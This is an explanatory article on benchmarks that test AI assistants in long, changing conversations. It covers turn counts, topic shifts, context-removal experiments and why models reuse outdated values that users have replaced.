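# Testing AI assistants on long, changing conversations: the limits of short multi-turn benchmarks and the use of checkpoint scoring

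## What a multi-turn benchmark is and why its conversations were called too short

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare AI models on the same test. Many of the best-known benchmarks for language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, consist of self-contained questions. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of the field, lists MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) among these single-turn tests. Conversations with an assistant usually run longer than one question, and the right answer to the latest message can depend on something the user wrote several messages earlier. A multi-turn benchmark tests whether a model gets such answers right.

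### The parts of a multi-turn benchmark

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. Each item in a multi-turn benchmark consists of a history of earlier turns and a final request, which the model under test answers. A scorer grades each response, and an aggregate combines the grades into one score for the model.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example that shows all of this. A user asks where to take a girlfriend for dinner. When the assistant asks for details, the user says that they are in Chicago, that they both love Italian food and, in passing, that she has nut allergies. The assistant suggests some restaurants. The user then asks for dessert recipes to make for her, with all ingredients listed. This last request doesn't mention nuts, so a model that considers only that request may well suggest something with almonds. The scorer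 is a single question: do any of the recipes contain nuts? (The passing answer here is "no", though in MultiChallenge it is usually "yes".) The aggregate is an average pass rate, and the best model of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 41.4%.

A checkpoint is a yes-or-no question like this one about a single thing the response must get right. MultiChallenge has one checkpoint per conversation, while other benchmarks have several. In most recent benchmarks, another language model, called the judge model, grades the responses. It can answer checkpoints or give each response an overall score, typically from 1 to 10.

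Models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. If a conversation's history outgrows the window, some of it has to be removed. Most of the conversations in the benchmarks discussed here are far too short to fill the window.

Benchmark designers also have to decide who writes the assistant's half of the history. *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses prepared replies, so every model answers from the same history. *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lets each model continue from its own earlier replies, mistakes included, and measures how much difference this makes. On tasks where the model had to keep following an instruction from the first turn, Mixtral-Instruct-8x7B scored 3.21 out of 10 with its own replies in the history and 7.11 with correct ones. GPT-4, which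 made few mistakes, went from 9.71 to 9.89. Kwan and colleagues attribute the gap to prepared replies both stopping early errors from spreading and giving the model examples to imitate. A benchmark with prepared histories can therefore overrate a model that would make early mistakes in a real conversation.

### From MT-Bench to MultiChallenge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, the first in this line of multi-turn benchmarks, to test how well assistants satisfy human preferences. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. In one, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Open-ended tasks like this have no answer key, so Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge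 and checked its verdicts against those of people.

Two turns leave little room for problems to develop. MT-Bench++, also from 2023, extended the 80 dialogues to eight turns each. For MT-Eval, released in January 2024, Kwan and colleagues looked through real conversations and sorted what users do into four patterns. In Recollection, the model must use information or follow an instruction from an early turn. In Expansion, the user asks for different tasks on one subject. In Refinement, the user adds or changes requirements, and in Follow-up, the user asks about the assistant's last reply. The benchmark has 168 dialogues and 1,170 turns. For three of the four patterns, the researchers also wrote single-turn versions of the same requests to measure how much the conversational form lowered scores. Llama-2-chat-13B scored 7.55 out of ten on the single-turn versions and 5.47 in conversation, while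 GPT-4 scored a third of a point lower in conversation.

MT-Bench-101 followed in February 2024 with more but shorter dialogues, 1,388 in total. Bai and colleagues divided conversational ability into 13 tasks, including remembering earlier details, resolving pronouns, standing by a correct answer under pressure and handling a change of topic. A judge model scores each turn from 1 to 10, and the dialogue receives its lowest turn score.

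By January 2025 these tests had largely stopped separating the best models, a problem researchers call saturation. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues wrote that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all got near-perfect results on MT-Bench and MT-Eval. This seems a bit strong for MT-Eval, since Kwan and colleagues had reported 9.03 for GPT-4 overall and only 7.85 on Refinement. There is little doubt about MT-Bench, since *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) put frontier models above 9 out of 10.

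MultiChallenge was a response to the saturation of older multi-turn benchmarks. Every model that Sirdeshmukh and colleagues tested on it scored below 50%, partly because they had kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models had failed. Its conversations average only five turns, fewer than MT-Eval's, so a multi-turn test can be hard even when its conversations are short. The saturation of the older sets is therefore not in itself evidence that their conversations were too short.

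### The turn counts

The complaint about length is a separate one. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Agent*, wrote in April 2026 that existing datasets typically have "short (<10 turns), linear contexts" and so miss the topic shifts that matter for long-range reasoning. They were not the first to object. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *One Battle After Another*, had already complained that most benchmarks stay below seven turns, and built EvolIF, whose conversations continue until the model has failed too many times in a row. Hu and colleagues offered a new benchmark of their own, Non-linear Task Multi-turn Dialogue (NTM), and compared it with three older sets:

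| Benchmark | Average turns | Maximum turns | Total turns | Non-linear evolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiChallenge | 5 | 10 | 1,365 | No |
| MT-Eval | 7 | 14 | 1,170 | No |
| MT-Bench-101 | 3 | 7 | 4,208 | No |
| NTM | 17 | 27 | 6,931 | Yes |

The gap in average length is large, but "fewer than 10 turns" does not fit the maximum column, where MultiChallenge reaches 10 and MT-Eval 14. It also describes MT-Eval's typical dialogue poorly. MT-Eval's average of seven turns comes from mixing 80 Follow-up dialogues, counted at three turns each, with 38 Recollection dialogues of ten turns and 40 Refinement dialogues of twelve. The 78 dialogues with ten or more turns make up 46% of the 168 dialogues and contain nearly three quarters of all the turns. Each Follow-up dialogue also continues a two-turn MT-Bench question, so the model works with five turns rather than three.

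Some of the maximum lengths are also uncertain. In the task-by-task breakdown by Kwan and colleagues, the longest dialogues have 12 turns, not 14. *SEQUOR* (2026), a paper on a benchmark with 50-turn conversations, gives a maximum of six turns for MT-Bench-101, while Hu and colleagues give seven. These discrepancies don't change the ranking, but they do mean that the shortest NTM conversations, at a nominal ten turns, are no longer than the longest ones in MultiChallenge and shorter than a quarter of the dialogues in MT-Eval.

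NTM's conversations were also the longest for only a short time. SEQUOR appeared in May 2026, and in July Ye and colleagues published Hy-MultiTurn, a Chinese-language benchmark with conversations of 12 to 76 turns.

### Were the older conversations linear?

A linear conversation stays on one subject, and each turn builds on the last. Hu and colleagues call a conversation non-linear when the user jumps between topics, keeps several threads going, returns to an earlier subject or revises an earlier request. In their table, they mark all three older sets "No" for non-linearity, which is too harsh on each set by their own definition.

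MT-Bench-101 has the clearest counterexample, a task named Topic Shift. Bai and colleagues generated its dialogues with a prompt that has the user discuss one subject, switch to a completely unrelated one in the second turn, and return to the first in the third with a more specific question. This is about as non-linear as three turns can be. However, the task makes up only 83 of the benchmark's 1,388 dialogues, and it was already easy for good models in 2024, when GPT-4 scored 9.83 out of 10.

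MultiChallenge's non-linear conversations are in a category called reliable versioned editing, which makes up 41 of its 273 conversations. In these, users work on a document or plan with the assistant, then abandon the current draft and go back to an older one. One request refers to the plan as it was before a workshop's end time changed, so the model has to work out which of several versions the user means. In their comparison of benchmarks, Ye and colleagues say MultiChallenge partly covers updated and overridden constraints.

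MT-Eval is a less clear case because its Refinement dialogues do contain changing instructions. In the printed examples, however, the user mostly adds requirements (summarise the story, focus on the quest, use at most 30 words, write in the first person) and less often withdraws earlier ones. At the seventh turn the dialogue moves to a second task on the same document, and the user does not return to the first.

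Jia and colleagues were less critical than Hu and colleagues. Jia and colleagues' comparison table marks MT-Eval and MT-Bench-101 as "partially satisfied" for topic transitions (MultiChallenge is not in the table). But that column measures something somewhat different from Hu and colleagues' column. It covers only whether a dialogue has more than one topic, and a conversation could meet that standard while going through its topics in strict order. The partial marks therefore don't directly refute Hu and colleagues' "No", and the benchmarks' dialogues provide better evidence against it.

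Hu and colleagues are right if they mean that none of the older sets is non-linear throughout. They designed every NTM dialogue to contain several topic shifts and several revised instructions, and to end in a task that draws on the whole conversation. The older benchmarks confine such moves to certain categories and usually use one kind at a time. This is a difference of degree, which a yes/no column records badly. Hu and colleagues were also looking for a dataset on which to test Context-Agent, their method for storing a conversation as a tree of topics, and they say that existing datasets could not show its advantages.

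### Turns, tokens and distance

"Longer conversation" can mean at least three things: more turns, more text, or a greater distance between a fact and the point where the model has to use it. A benchmark can increase one of these without increasing the others.

Conversations with similar numbers of turns can contain very different amounts of text. MultiChallenge conversations average five turns and about 1,230 words, while MT-Bench-101 dialogues average three turns and about 200 words, so MultiChallenge has less than twice as many turns but about six times as much text. Even with the number of turns held fixed, the amount of text varies from model to model. In 20-turn NTM conversations with the full history included, Hu and colleagues counted an average of 9,535 tokens of context per turn for GPT-4.1 and 7,189 for Llama 3.1-70B, presumably because models write replies of different lengths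 and divide text into tokens differently. The smallest context window among the four models they tested was 64,000 tokens, and they confirm that the conversations fit, so failures in NTM do not happen because the beginning of the conversation has dropped out of the window.

The distance between a request and the earlier turn it depends on is harder to see from summary statistics. In a Follow-up dialogue from MT-Eval, the user always asks about the previous reply, so the distance stays at one turn however long the conversation gets. In an Expansion dialogue, every task concerns a document from the first turn, so the distance grows with each turn.

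Kwan and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to isolating distance. They took the Refinement task, in which the user supplies a document and then makes requests about it, and inserted unrelated turns from real conversations. In one version the extra turns came before the document, in the other between the document and the requests. The number of added turns was the same, and only in the second version did they push the document further from its use. With six added turns, the scores out of 10 were:

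| Model | No added turns | Six before the document | Six between document and requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 7.79 | 7.65 | 7.97 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.62 | 5.89 | 5.56 |
| Qwen-chat-14B | 6.30 | 6.18 | 5.17 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 6.53 | 6.83 | 6.08 |
| Mixtral-Instruct-8x7B | 6.90 | 6.89 | 6.33 |

Extra turns hurt the four weaker models more when they came between the document and the requests than when they came first. Two of the four, Mistral and Mixtral, lost little or nothing when the extra turns came first, so adding turns did not reliably hurt performance unless they separated the document from the requests. The inserted turns also interrupted the subject, so some of the damage may come from the topic shift rather than the distance. Neither arrangement affected GPT-4 much, even in early 2024, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about current models.

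Ye and colleagues draw a related conclusion from a much longer benchmark. They argue that the central difficulty is keeping track of what is currently true in the conversation, rather than context length alone. In one of their tasks, the user complains early on about cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for easy flowers to keep at home. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so a list that includes them fails. The turns in between, about skincare, television and yoga, add distance without making the question more complicated. Ye and colleagues checked that such inserted turns neither change the answer nor give it away.

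An average of 17 turns likewise does not show that an NTM task depends on much earlier turns. In the 15-turn example that Hu and colleagues give, the user plans a family trip, switches from Hokkaido to Thailand, digresses to the safety of flying, returns to the itinerary, and then asks for a complete travel memorandum. The food suggestions must account for a seafood allergy, which comes up in turn 14, one turn before the request.

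## How to tell whether an answer depends on distant turns

Even a conversation with many turns tests long-range reasoning only if it contains a long-range dependency, meaning that the right answer needs information from many turns back.

The final message in a conversation may be self-contained. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from real ChatGPT conversations, in which the user asks for a description of an unmade Christopher Nolan film and then for an outline of an unmade Wes Anderson film. A model can answer the second request without seeing the first, and the same would be true after thirty such requests. In other conversations the answer does depend on an earlier fact, but that fact is in the previous turn, as with the seafood allergy in NTM's family trip example.

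It is harder to notice when someone, often the assistant, repeats an early fact later in the conversation. Ye and colleagues gave models a fixed history, once with replies written by GPT-5.5 and once with the same user messages but no substantive replies. On tasks where the user had mentioned an important constraint only in passing, models did better with the GPT-5.5 replies than with their own, but this advantage disappeared when those replies were removed. Ye and colleagues think that good replies restate such constraints as conditions to respect. So an answer that seems to depend on something the user said 40 turns ago may depend only on a reply from five turns ago.

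A model can also pass without using the history. In MultiChallenge's dessert example, a model that suggests panna cotta passes whether or not it took the nut allergy into account.

### The context-removal test

A context-removal test checks for dependence directly. Researchers delete part of the history, keep the final message the same, and see whether the answer or its score changes. A thorough version compares five conditions:

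| What the model receives | If the score is lower than with the full history | If the score is unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Last exchange and final message | The answer needs something from before the last exchange | The last exchange contains enough |
| Final message only | The answer needs something from the history | The message is self-contained, or the item is easy to pass by luck |
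| Full history minus one turn | That turn contributes something the other turns don't replace | The turn is irrelevant, or another turn repeats it |
| Full history minus a matched irrelevant turn | Deleting a turn does damage in itself | A drop after deleting the relevant turn comes from the lost information |

The baseline run, with the full history, comes first because only items the model passes there can show whether its answer depends on distant turns. If the model already fails an item, removing turns can't lower its score. Removing turns can also raise the score, which suggests that the history was distracting or misleading the model.

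The dessert example shows why the last-exchange condition is needed. A model given only the final request has no information about the allergy, so the answer depends on the history. But in the printed conversation, the user mentions the allergy in the turn just before the request, so the last exchange would be enough. The item tests whether the model identifies an allergy mentioned one turn earlier as relevant.

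A drop in the last-exchange condition is still weak evidence of a long-range dependency, because the missing fact may be only two turns back. Keeping more turns helps show how far back the fact is. On NTM, Hu and colleagues found that keeping only the last four turns cut the average share of checkpoints GPT-4.1 passed from 86.0% to 55.2%. To find which earlier turn matters, researchers have to delete turns one at a time.

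Single deletions need the matched control because they shorten the history and can leave it disjointed, such as when an answer remains but its question is gone. They also need a second control, a rerun of the unedited conversation, because models can give different answers to the same input.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 237 conversations in which a model had received a task in pieces over several turns and done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one assistant reply at a time with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages and scored the new final answer. On average, replacing the reply made no difference at 58% of the positions they tried, raised the score at 32% and lowered it at 11%. They then repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects twice more, at the setting meant to make a model's output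 as repeatable as possible. Only 43 of the 60 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times, so a single changed answer is not much evidence that a turn mattered. In a smaller experiment with one model, they compared edited conversations with unedited reruns and still found an average gain from editing, so the effect wasn't just noise.

Removing earlier turns also doesn't show why a model fails when it has the full history. The model may have lost track of a fact, or it may be unable to do the task even when given the fact directly. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of conversations that include images and other media, separates these two causes by giving models the same question and material either directly or only through earlier turns. Median accuracy on open questions was 93.7% with direct presentation and 72.3% through the history, so most of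 the errors in the history condition came from failures to use the history.

### Deleting the message that changed the answer

Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) ran a particularly clean version of the single-deletion step in *TPBench*, which they built to evaluate methods that shorten a conversation's history. They needed to know where each answer came from, so they used MultiWOZ and SGD, two existing collections of dialogues about services such as hotels and trains. The annotations in these collections record what the user wants at each point. When a user changes a train's departure time, the annotation changes at that message, so Park and colleagues could ask a model for the current departure time and know which message had last changed it.

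They deleted that message from the full dialogue and asked again. As a control, they deleted an irrelevant message from the same speaker, choosing the closest match in length and position. In a second comparison they deleted the update along with every other message, from either side, that stated the new value, and matched this with an equal number of irrelevant messages. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, and its accuracy was:

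| Condition | SGD | MultiWOZ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full dialogue | 67.2% | 80.1% |
| Without the update message | 50.8% | 39.1% |
| Without one matched irrelevant message | 67.2% | 80.1% |
| Without the update and all messages stating the value | 7.0% | 1.9% |
| Without the same number of irrelevant messages | 64.8% | 81.1% |

(The SGD column covers 128 questions. The MultiWOZ column covers 161, or 159 in the last two rows.)

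In the controls, removing one irrelevant message changed none of the model's 128 answers on SGD and four of its answers on MultiWOZ. Shorter or disjointed dialogues are therefore unlikely to explain the drops.

The SGD dialogues also contain a lot of repetition. Without the update message, the model still answered half of the questions correctly. In 102 of these 128 dialogues, a system message stated the new value in full, often to confirm it. In 68 of them, the user's update didn't contain the complete value, presumably sometimes because the user was accepting the system's proposal. If Park and colleagues had deleted only the update message, they would have greatly underestimated how much the SGD answers depend on the dialogue. They also tested 100 synthetic dialogues in which only three messages contain the answer. Deleting those three reduced accuracy from 80% to zero, while the matched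 control left it at 80%.

On MultiWOZ, the model gave a value the user had since replaced in 6% of cases when it had the full dialogue, 29% when the update was removed, and 48% when every statement of the new value was removed. It explicitly declined to answer in at most 1.3% of cases in any condition. A user whose correction has dropped out of the history would therefore often get the old plan back without warning.

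Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and current models might admit ignorance more often. The basic result should still hold for them, since any model can only guess a value it hasn't been given. But the experiment doesn't isolate distance. An update could come late in the dialogue, close to the question, so the results show that an answer depends on a particular message, but not that the message is distant. A test of long-range dependency would also have to sort the questions by how far back that message is.

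### How much history real chats need

Benchmark designers can put a dependency wherever they want. It's less clear how often users do so. Huang and colleagues, who released their study in February 2026, took 350 real conversations of five to ten turns from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. They had four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer each user message from the second onward under five conditions:

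- the full history
- the user's messages with a one-sentence summary of each assistant reply
- the last exchange only
- the user's messages with a placeholder for each reply
- no history at all

GPT-5 then compared each reduced-history response with the full-history one on quality and staying on topic. One researcher checked 80 of these comparisons and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic.

Surprisingly, all four models stayed on topic about as well with only the last exchange as with the full history, and three of the four did about as well on quality. Huang and colleagues counted two win rates as comparable if their confidence intervals were no more than 10 percentage points apart, a fairly generous standard because the rates could still differ significantly. With no history, no model's win rate was comparable to its full-history win rate on either measure.

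Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the user messages. It labelled 36.4% as new requests that a model could answer from the message alone, 30.5% as follow-ups with concrete feedback and 33.1% as follow-ups without concrete feedback. For 150 of the WildChat conversations, they also had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify which earlier turns each message referred to. They report that 40% of messages referred to nothing earlier than the previous exchange.

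This second figure is a bit odd. "At most" should include the self-contained messages, which would mean that 60% of the messages referred to something further back, and that hardly suggests the last exchange is all a model needs. (Perhaps the 40% excludes the self-contained messages.) Even if 60% is right, the two findings are compatible, because when a user is improving a piece of code or a draft, the latest reply usually contains the current version, with most earlier decisions built in. A user can refer to something from turn two, and the model can still find its effects in turn seven.

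Removing history sometimes improved the answer. In one conversation, the user had GPT-5.2 write code for UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and two turns later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. With the full history, the model copied a setting from the UMAP code that doesn't work with t-SNE, but without its earlier replies it wrote correct code. Huang and colleagues call such carried-over errors context pollution, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged it in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses (14.3%). This complicates removal tests, because the average score can stay the same when some answers get worse without the history and others get better.

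*Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, August 2026) seems at first to suggest the opposite. Tannenbaum took 180 conversations, half from a private commercial collection and half from PRISM, a public dataset. GPT-5.4-mini answered the final user message in each conversation three times: with the full conversation, with the message alone, and with the message plus a summary of the earlier turns in at most 160 words. GPT-5.5 judged whether the answers differed materially, meaning in a way that could change what the user does. Material differences included a different recommendation, a broken constraint, a different kind of deliverable, or a request for clarification in place of an answer. Differences in wording, tone or detail did not count.

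Without the history, 44.7% of answers were materially different (95% confidence interval 33.8% to 56.1%). This estimate weights the two sources by the number of eligible conversations in each. The rate was 68.5% for the commercial conversations and 35.4% for PRISM. Answers written with the full history also satisfied the request better, averaging 3.80 out of 4, compared with 3.31 for answers written from the message alone.

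Tannenbaum lists an address at Aiso, a company in Tel Aviv, and discusses what the result means for tools that track which brands AI answers mention. This calls for some caution, particularly about the commercial conversations, which outsiders can't inspect. As safeguards, Tannenbaum fixed the analysis before generating any answers and randomised the labels under which GPT-5.5 judged them. When GPT-5.5 judged 48 cases again in a different order, its verdicts matched the originals 91.7% of the time.

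A bigger problem is that the model answered only once per condition. If a user asks for a laptop recommendation, two runs with the same full history might recommend different laptops, and the judge would count this as a material difference. Tannenbaum acknowledges that the study can't separate this variation from the effect of context. The summary condition gives some idea of how large the variation could be. Answers based on the summary satisfied the request almost as well as full-history answers (3.78 against 3.80), yet 30.8% of them were materially different. Some of that 30.8% is probably ordinary variation between runs, and the rest comes from what the summary lost. If reruns with the full history would differ no more often than the summary answers did, missing history accounts for at least 13.9 of the 44.7 percentage points. The true figure is probably higher, but Tannenbaum's headline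 rate of 44.7% shouldn't be read as the share of answers that need the history.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both found that deleting the whole history hurts, and Huang and colleagues classified almost two thirds of messages as not self-contained. Their more surprising result comes from keeping only the last exchange, a condition Tannenbaum did not include. A final message such as "Which is better?" makes no sense alone but may be clear after one previous turn.

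The two studies also measured different things. Huang and colleagues asked which response was better, while Tannenbaum asked whether the user might act differently. Two answers can be equally good and still recommend different products, as the summary condition shows. The samples differ too. Huang and colleagues tested every message after the first, while Tannenbaum tested only final messages and excluded simple thanks and goodbyes. Neither study shows how many answers depend on something ten or more turns back. The chats in the first study were too short for this to happen often, and the second study had no condition that could detect it.

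Average preferences are also a limited measure of safety. If the last exchange is enough to answer 95% of messages and the other 5% involve a forgotten allergy, the average will barely change.

### MultiChallenge and the number of turns

MultiChallenge offers another angle, because its conversations vary in length and all of them are hard. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues divided the 273 conversations into four types of challenge, which place the needed information differently:

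- Instruction retention (69 conversations). The user sets a rule in the first turn and never contradicts it. In one example the user is planning a children's film festival and rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18.
- Inference memory (113 conversations). The final request depends on a detail about the user from an earlier turn, but doesn't ask for it. The nut allergy belongs here.
- Reliable versioned editing (41 conversations). The user refers back to one of several versions of a document or plan.
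- Self-coherence (50 conversations). The user's final message conflicts with something the assistant said. In one example, the assistant has explained that an e-reader needs registering after it connects to wifi, and the user later suggests that the only step left is to choose a book.

In the first type, the rule is always in the first turn, so a longer conversation puts it further from the final request. The other types don't fix this distance, so the final answer in a ten-turn conversation can depend on turn one or turn nine.

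Sirdeshmukh and colleagues plotted each model's score against the number of turns and found no visible trend. They infer that length alone does not make the benchmark hard, because all of the conversations are short compared with what the models can take in. They argue that the difficulty may instead come from the reasoning that the context requires.

The first part of this seems right, because models that failed on five-turn conversations were clearly having trouble with something other than length. The claim that extra turns add no difficulty is much weaker, mainly because of how the researchers built the dataset. One language model played the user and tried to make a second model fail. The conversation stopped when the second model failed, and the researchers discarded conversations that reached the turn limit without a failure. They also applied the filter described earlier, which was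 based on failures by six leading models. A conversation therefore had to be hard to enter the dataset, whatever its length. Even if longer conversations are harder in general, this selection would hide much of the difference.

The plot also covers at most ten turns and measures total length rather than distance. Other evidence on distance is mixed. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.005) between how far a reply was from the final message and how much replacing it changed the score. But they edited only the assistant's replies, so their result doesn't show how well models remember distant facts from the user. In the experiment by Kwan and colleagues described earlier, unrelated turns between a document and the requests about it hurt weaker models' performance. In *When History Helps and Hurts*, 12 of 13 models did worse on open questions with long histories than with short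 ones, although the long histories also differed in content.

### The case for short benchmarks

The best argument for short benchmarks is that most conversations are short. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports the number of exchanges per conversation in two collections of real chats. In WildChat, the median is two and the mean is 3.3. In ShareChat, which covers several assistants, the median is three for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and one for Perplexity. In the customer service chats that *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) analyses, the median is three user messages, and almost a quarter of conversations have just one. Nearly 60% of WildChat conversations contain fewer than 1,000 tokens, according to *ThoughtTrace* (2026). By these standards, MultiChallenge's five turns are more than a typical chat has, and NTM's 17 are unusual.

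Short conversations can also be hard enough to make useful tests. Li and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the same tasks either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Splitting up the tasks lowered average scores by 0.14 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large drop for such short conversations; the ones they later edited had only about seven turns each.

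MultiChallenge didn't saturate quickly either. In Scale Labs' *multichallenge update*, which uses a refined version of the dataset and a new judge, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest overall at 65.67%, and the best score on versioned editing was 57.50%. Those models date from late 2025 and newer ones may well do better, but Scale Labs could still tell models apart using conversations of about five turns.

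There is also a practical argument for short conversations. Trained annotators took an average of 74 minutes to finish one MultiChallenge item when they started from a machine-written draft, and 154 minutes without one. Longer conversations would presumably take more time to write and check. They would also give facts more chances to reappear where the designer didn't intend. With five turns, a person can read the whole conversation and see where the answer comes from.

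A short benchmark is a reasonable way to predict how an assistant will do in a typical chat, and probably a better one than a benchmark of 25-turn conversations. But most turns occur in conversations longer than the typical chat. For Gemini conversations in ShareChat, the median is three exchanges but the mean is 11.2. If half of the conversations have three exchanges or fewer, the other half must average at least 19. The same calculation for ChatGPT gives at least 12. Long conversations therefore account for a much larger share of messages than of conversations.

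MultiChallenge stops at ten turns, so it does not test those conversations. A model could pass every item and still forget a constraint after fifteen turns. The benchmark also cannot show whether performance declines gradually with distance or holds up until some point and then drops. In the customer-service data, about one conversation in twenty reaches ten user messages or more. For a company with millions of customers, that is a lot of people who may have to repeat themselves.

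## What topic shifts and revised instructions demand of a model

To answer correctly, a model must do more than find an earlier message, because the user may since have changed the condition in that message or may have meant it for a different topic. The model must keep track of which topic is active, which conditions apply to it, and which values the user has replaced. Researchers call this information the state of the conversation.

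Suppose a user asks for help planning a Friday dinner for six at 7 pm, with vegetarian food and a limit of £40 a head. In the second turn, they move the dinner to 8 pm. In the third, they change the subject and ask for a hotel for their parents that night, with a lift and under £150. In the fourth, they return to the dinner, move it to 8:30 pm and add a seventh guest. They then ask the assistant to write the booking message for the dinner.

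| After turn | Active topic | Dinner | Hotel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Dinner | Friday, 7 pm, six people, vegetarian, £40 a head | |
| 2 | Dinner | Friday, 8 pm, six people, vegetarian, £40 a head | |
| 3 | Hotel | No change | Friday, lift, under £150 |
| 4 | Dinner | Friday, 8:30 pm, seven people, vegetarian, £40 a head | No change |

The message should ask a restaurant for a table for seven at 8:30 pm on Friday, with vegetarian food within the budget. A model can get this wrong in at least four ways:

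- Stale value. The message asks for 8 pm, or for six people.
- Condition in the wrong topic. The message asks whether the restaurant has a lift.
- Dropped condition. The message leaves out vegetarian food, which the user mentioned only in the first turn but never withdrew.
- Wrong referent. The assistant writes to the hotel, having taken "it" to mean the room.

(Ye and colleagues divide the failures on Hy-MultiTurn into six types.)

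Avoiding one of these errors can cause another. A model that ignored everything before the latest topic shift would never ask the restaurant about a lift, but it would also drop the request for vegetarian food. A model that applied every condition it had seen would keep that request but ask the restaurant about a lift. Some values also belong to both topics. If the user moves the dinner to Saturday, it isn't clear whether the hotel booking should move too, and a good assistant would ask.

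### Relations between turns

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StructFlowBench*, studied real chats and identified six ways in which a turn can relate to earlier ones. Each has a different effect on the state:

| Relation | What the user does | What happens to the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-up | Builds on the previous turn | The topic and its conditions stay |
| Refinement | Modifies or clarifies the previous request | Some conditions change and the rest stay |
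| Recall | Refers to something two or more turns back | An earlier topic or value becomes active again |
| Expansion | Explores several subtopics of one theme | Conditions on the theme may apply to each subtopic |
| Summary | Asks for several earlier turns in one overview | Several topics become active together |
| Unrelatedness | Makes a request independent of earlier turns | A new topic starts with its own conditions |

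The fourth turn in the dinner example both recalls an earlier topic and changes a request. StructFlowBench can record only one of these relations, a simplification the researchers acknowledge.

The benchmark has 155 dialogues averaging 4.14 turns, and GPT-4o grades the responses using checkpoints. Refinement was the weakest relation for all 13 models. DeepSeek-V3, the best model overall, scored 0.80 on refinement and 0.99 on follow-up. The researchers attribute this to models applying the new request but forgetting older conditions that still hold. In their example, a user asks for a 200-word summary of a climate report, and Qwen2.5-14B writes 197 words. The user then asks for more specific recommendations and a cost-benefit analysis, and the second version has 217 words, which exceeds the original limit.

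This is a clear case of a dropped condition, but the refinement score is weaker evidence. Its checkpoint tests whether the new turn refines the previous one, not whether the response still meets the earlier conditions. The four strongest models all scored between 0.78 and 0.80, which may mean GPT-4o judged that about a fifth of the prepared user messages were not refinements, regardless of how the models answered. StructFlowBench has no such checkpoint for unrelated turns, so it does not directly measure how well models handle a topic shift.

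### Why replaced values come back

Older dialogue systems for tasks such as hotel booking kept an explicit state, a record of current values that they updated after each message. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, contrast this with language models, which usually answer directly from the conversation history. When the user moves dinner from 7 pm to 8 pm, both times remain in that history. The model has to select the time that currently applies and use it in the answer.

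Dokme and Heck found that replacing a value stated earlier in a conversation weakened its influence on models but did not remove it. They built 214 pairs of dialogues that differed only in whether a closing message replaced an earlier value, then stopped eight open models from drawing on the place where the user had first stated that value. This reduced the models' preference for the value by an average of 14.66 on a log-probability scale when it was still current, and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it.

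They also examined 687 cases where Qwen-7B left a condition out of a database search it wrote from the dialogue. In 230 cases, the model's internal activity showed no sign that it was tracking that kind of condition. In 38, it was tracking the condition but favoured a wrong value. In 197, neither problem appeared, yet the model still left the condition out. The remaining 222 were ambiguous. So a dropped condition doesn't always mean the model has lost the information.

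Updates can cause errors that the added length of a conversation doesn't explain. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed this in a simple task by repeatedly changing the value of a variable and using unrelated lines to keep the prompts equally long. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the value never changed, and got worse as the number of old values grew. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o handled more changes but still made errors with 64 old values, though it answered every equally long prompt without changes correctly.

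*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar comparison for facts stored in an assistant's memory. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when the memory also contained an unrelated fact. When an obsolete version of the relevant fact replaced the unrelated one, the model answered only 33 correctly, even though the memory still contained the newer version and the prompt explained which came later. The more recent Qwen3 dropped from 100% to 87.8%.

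It's less clear which old value a model will return. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that, across 39 models, competing values hurt recall of the latest value much more than recall of the first. Guo and colleagues instead found that wrong answers tended to be the more recent of the old values. The two tests used different procedures, so a checkpoint should test whether the response has the current value rather than look for a particular old value.

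Mentioning an old value again can also lead a model to use it. When Guo and colleagues moved a sentence that explicitly described a preference as out of date closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of old-value answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, although GPT-4o gave none in either position. A helpful confirmation such as "I've moved the dinner from 7 pm to 8 pm" could therefore lead a weak model to give the old time later.

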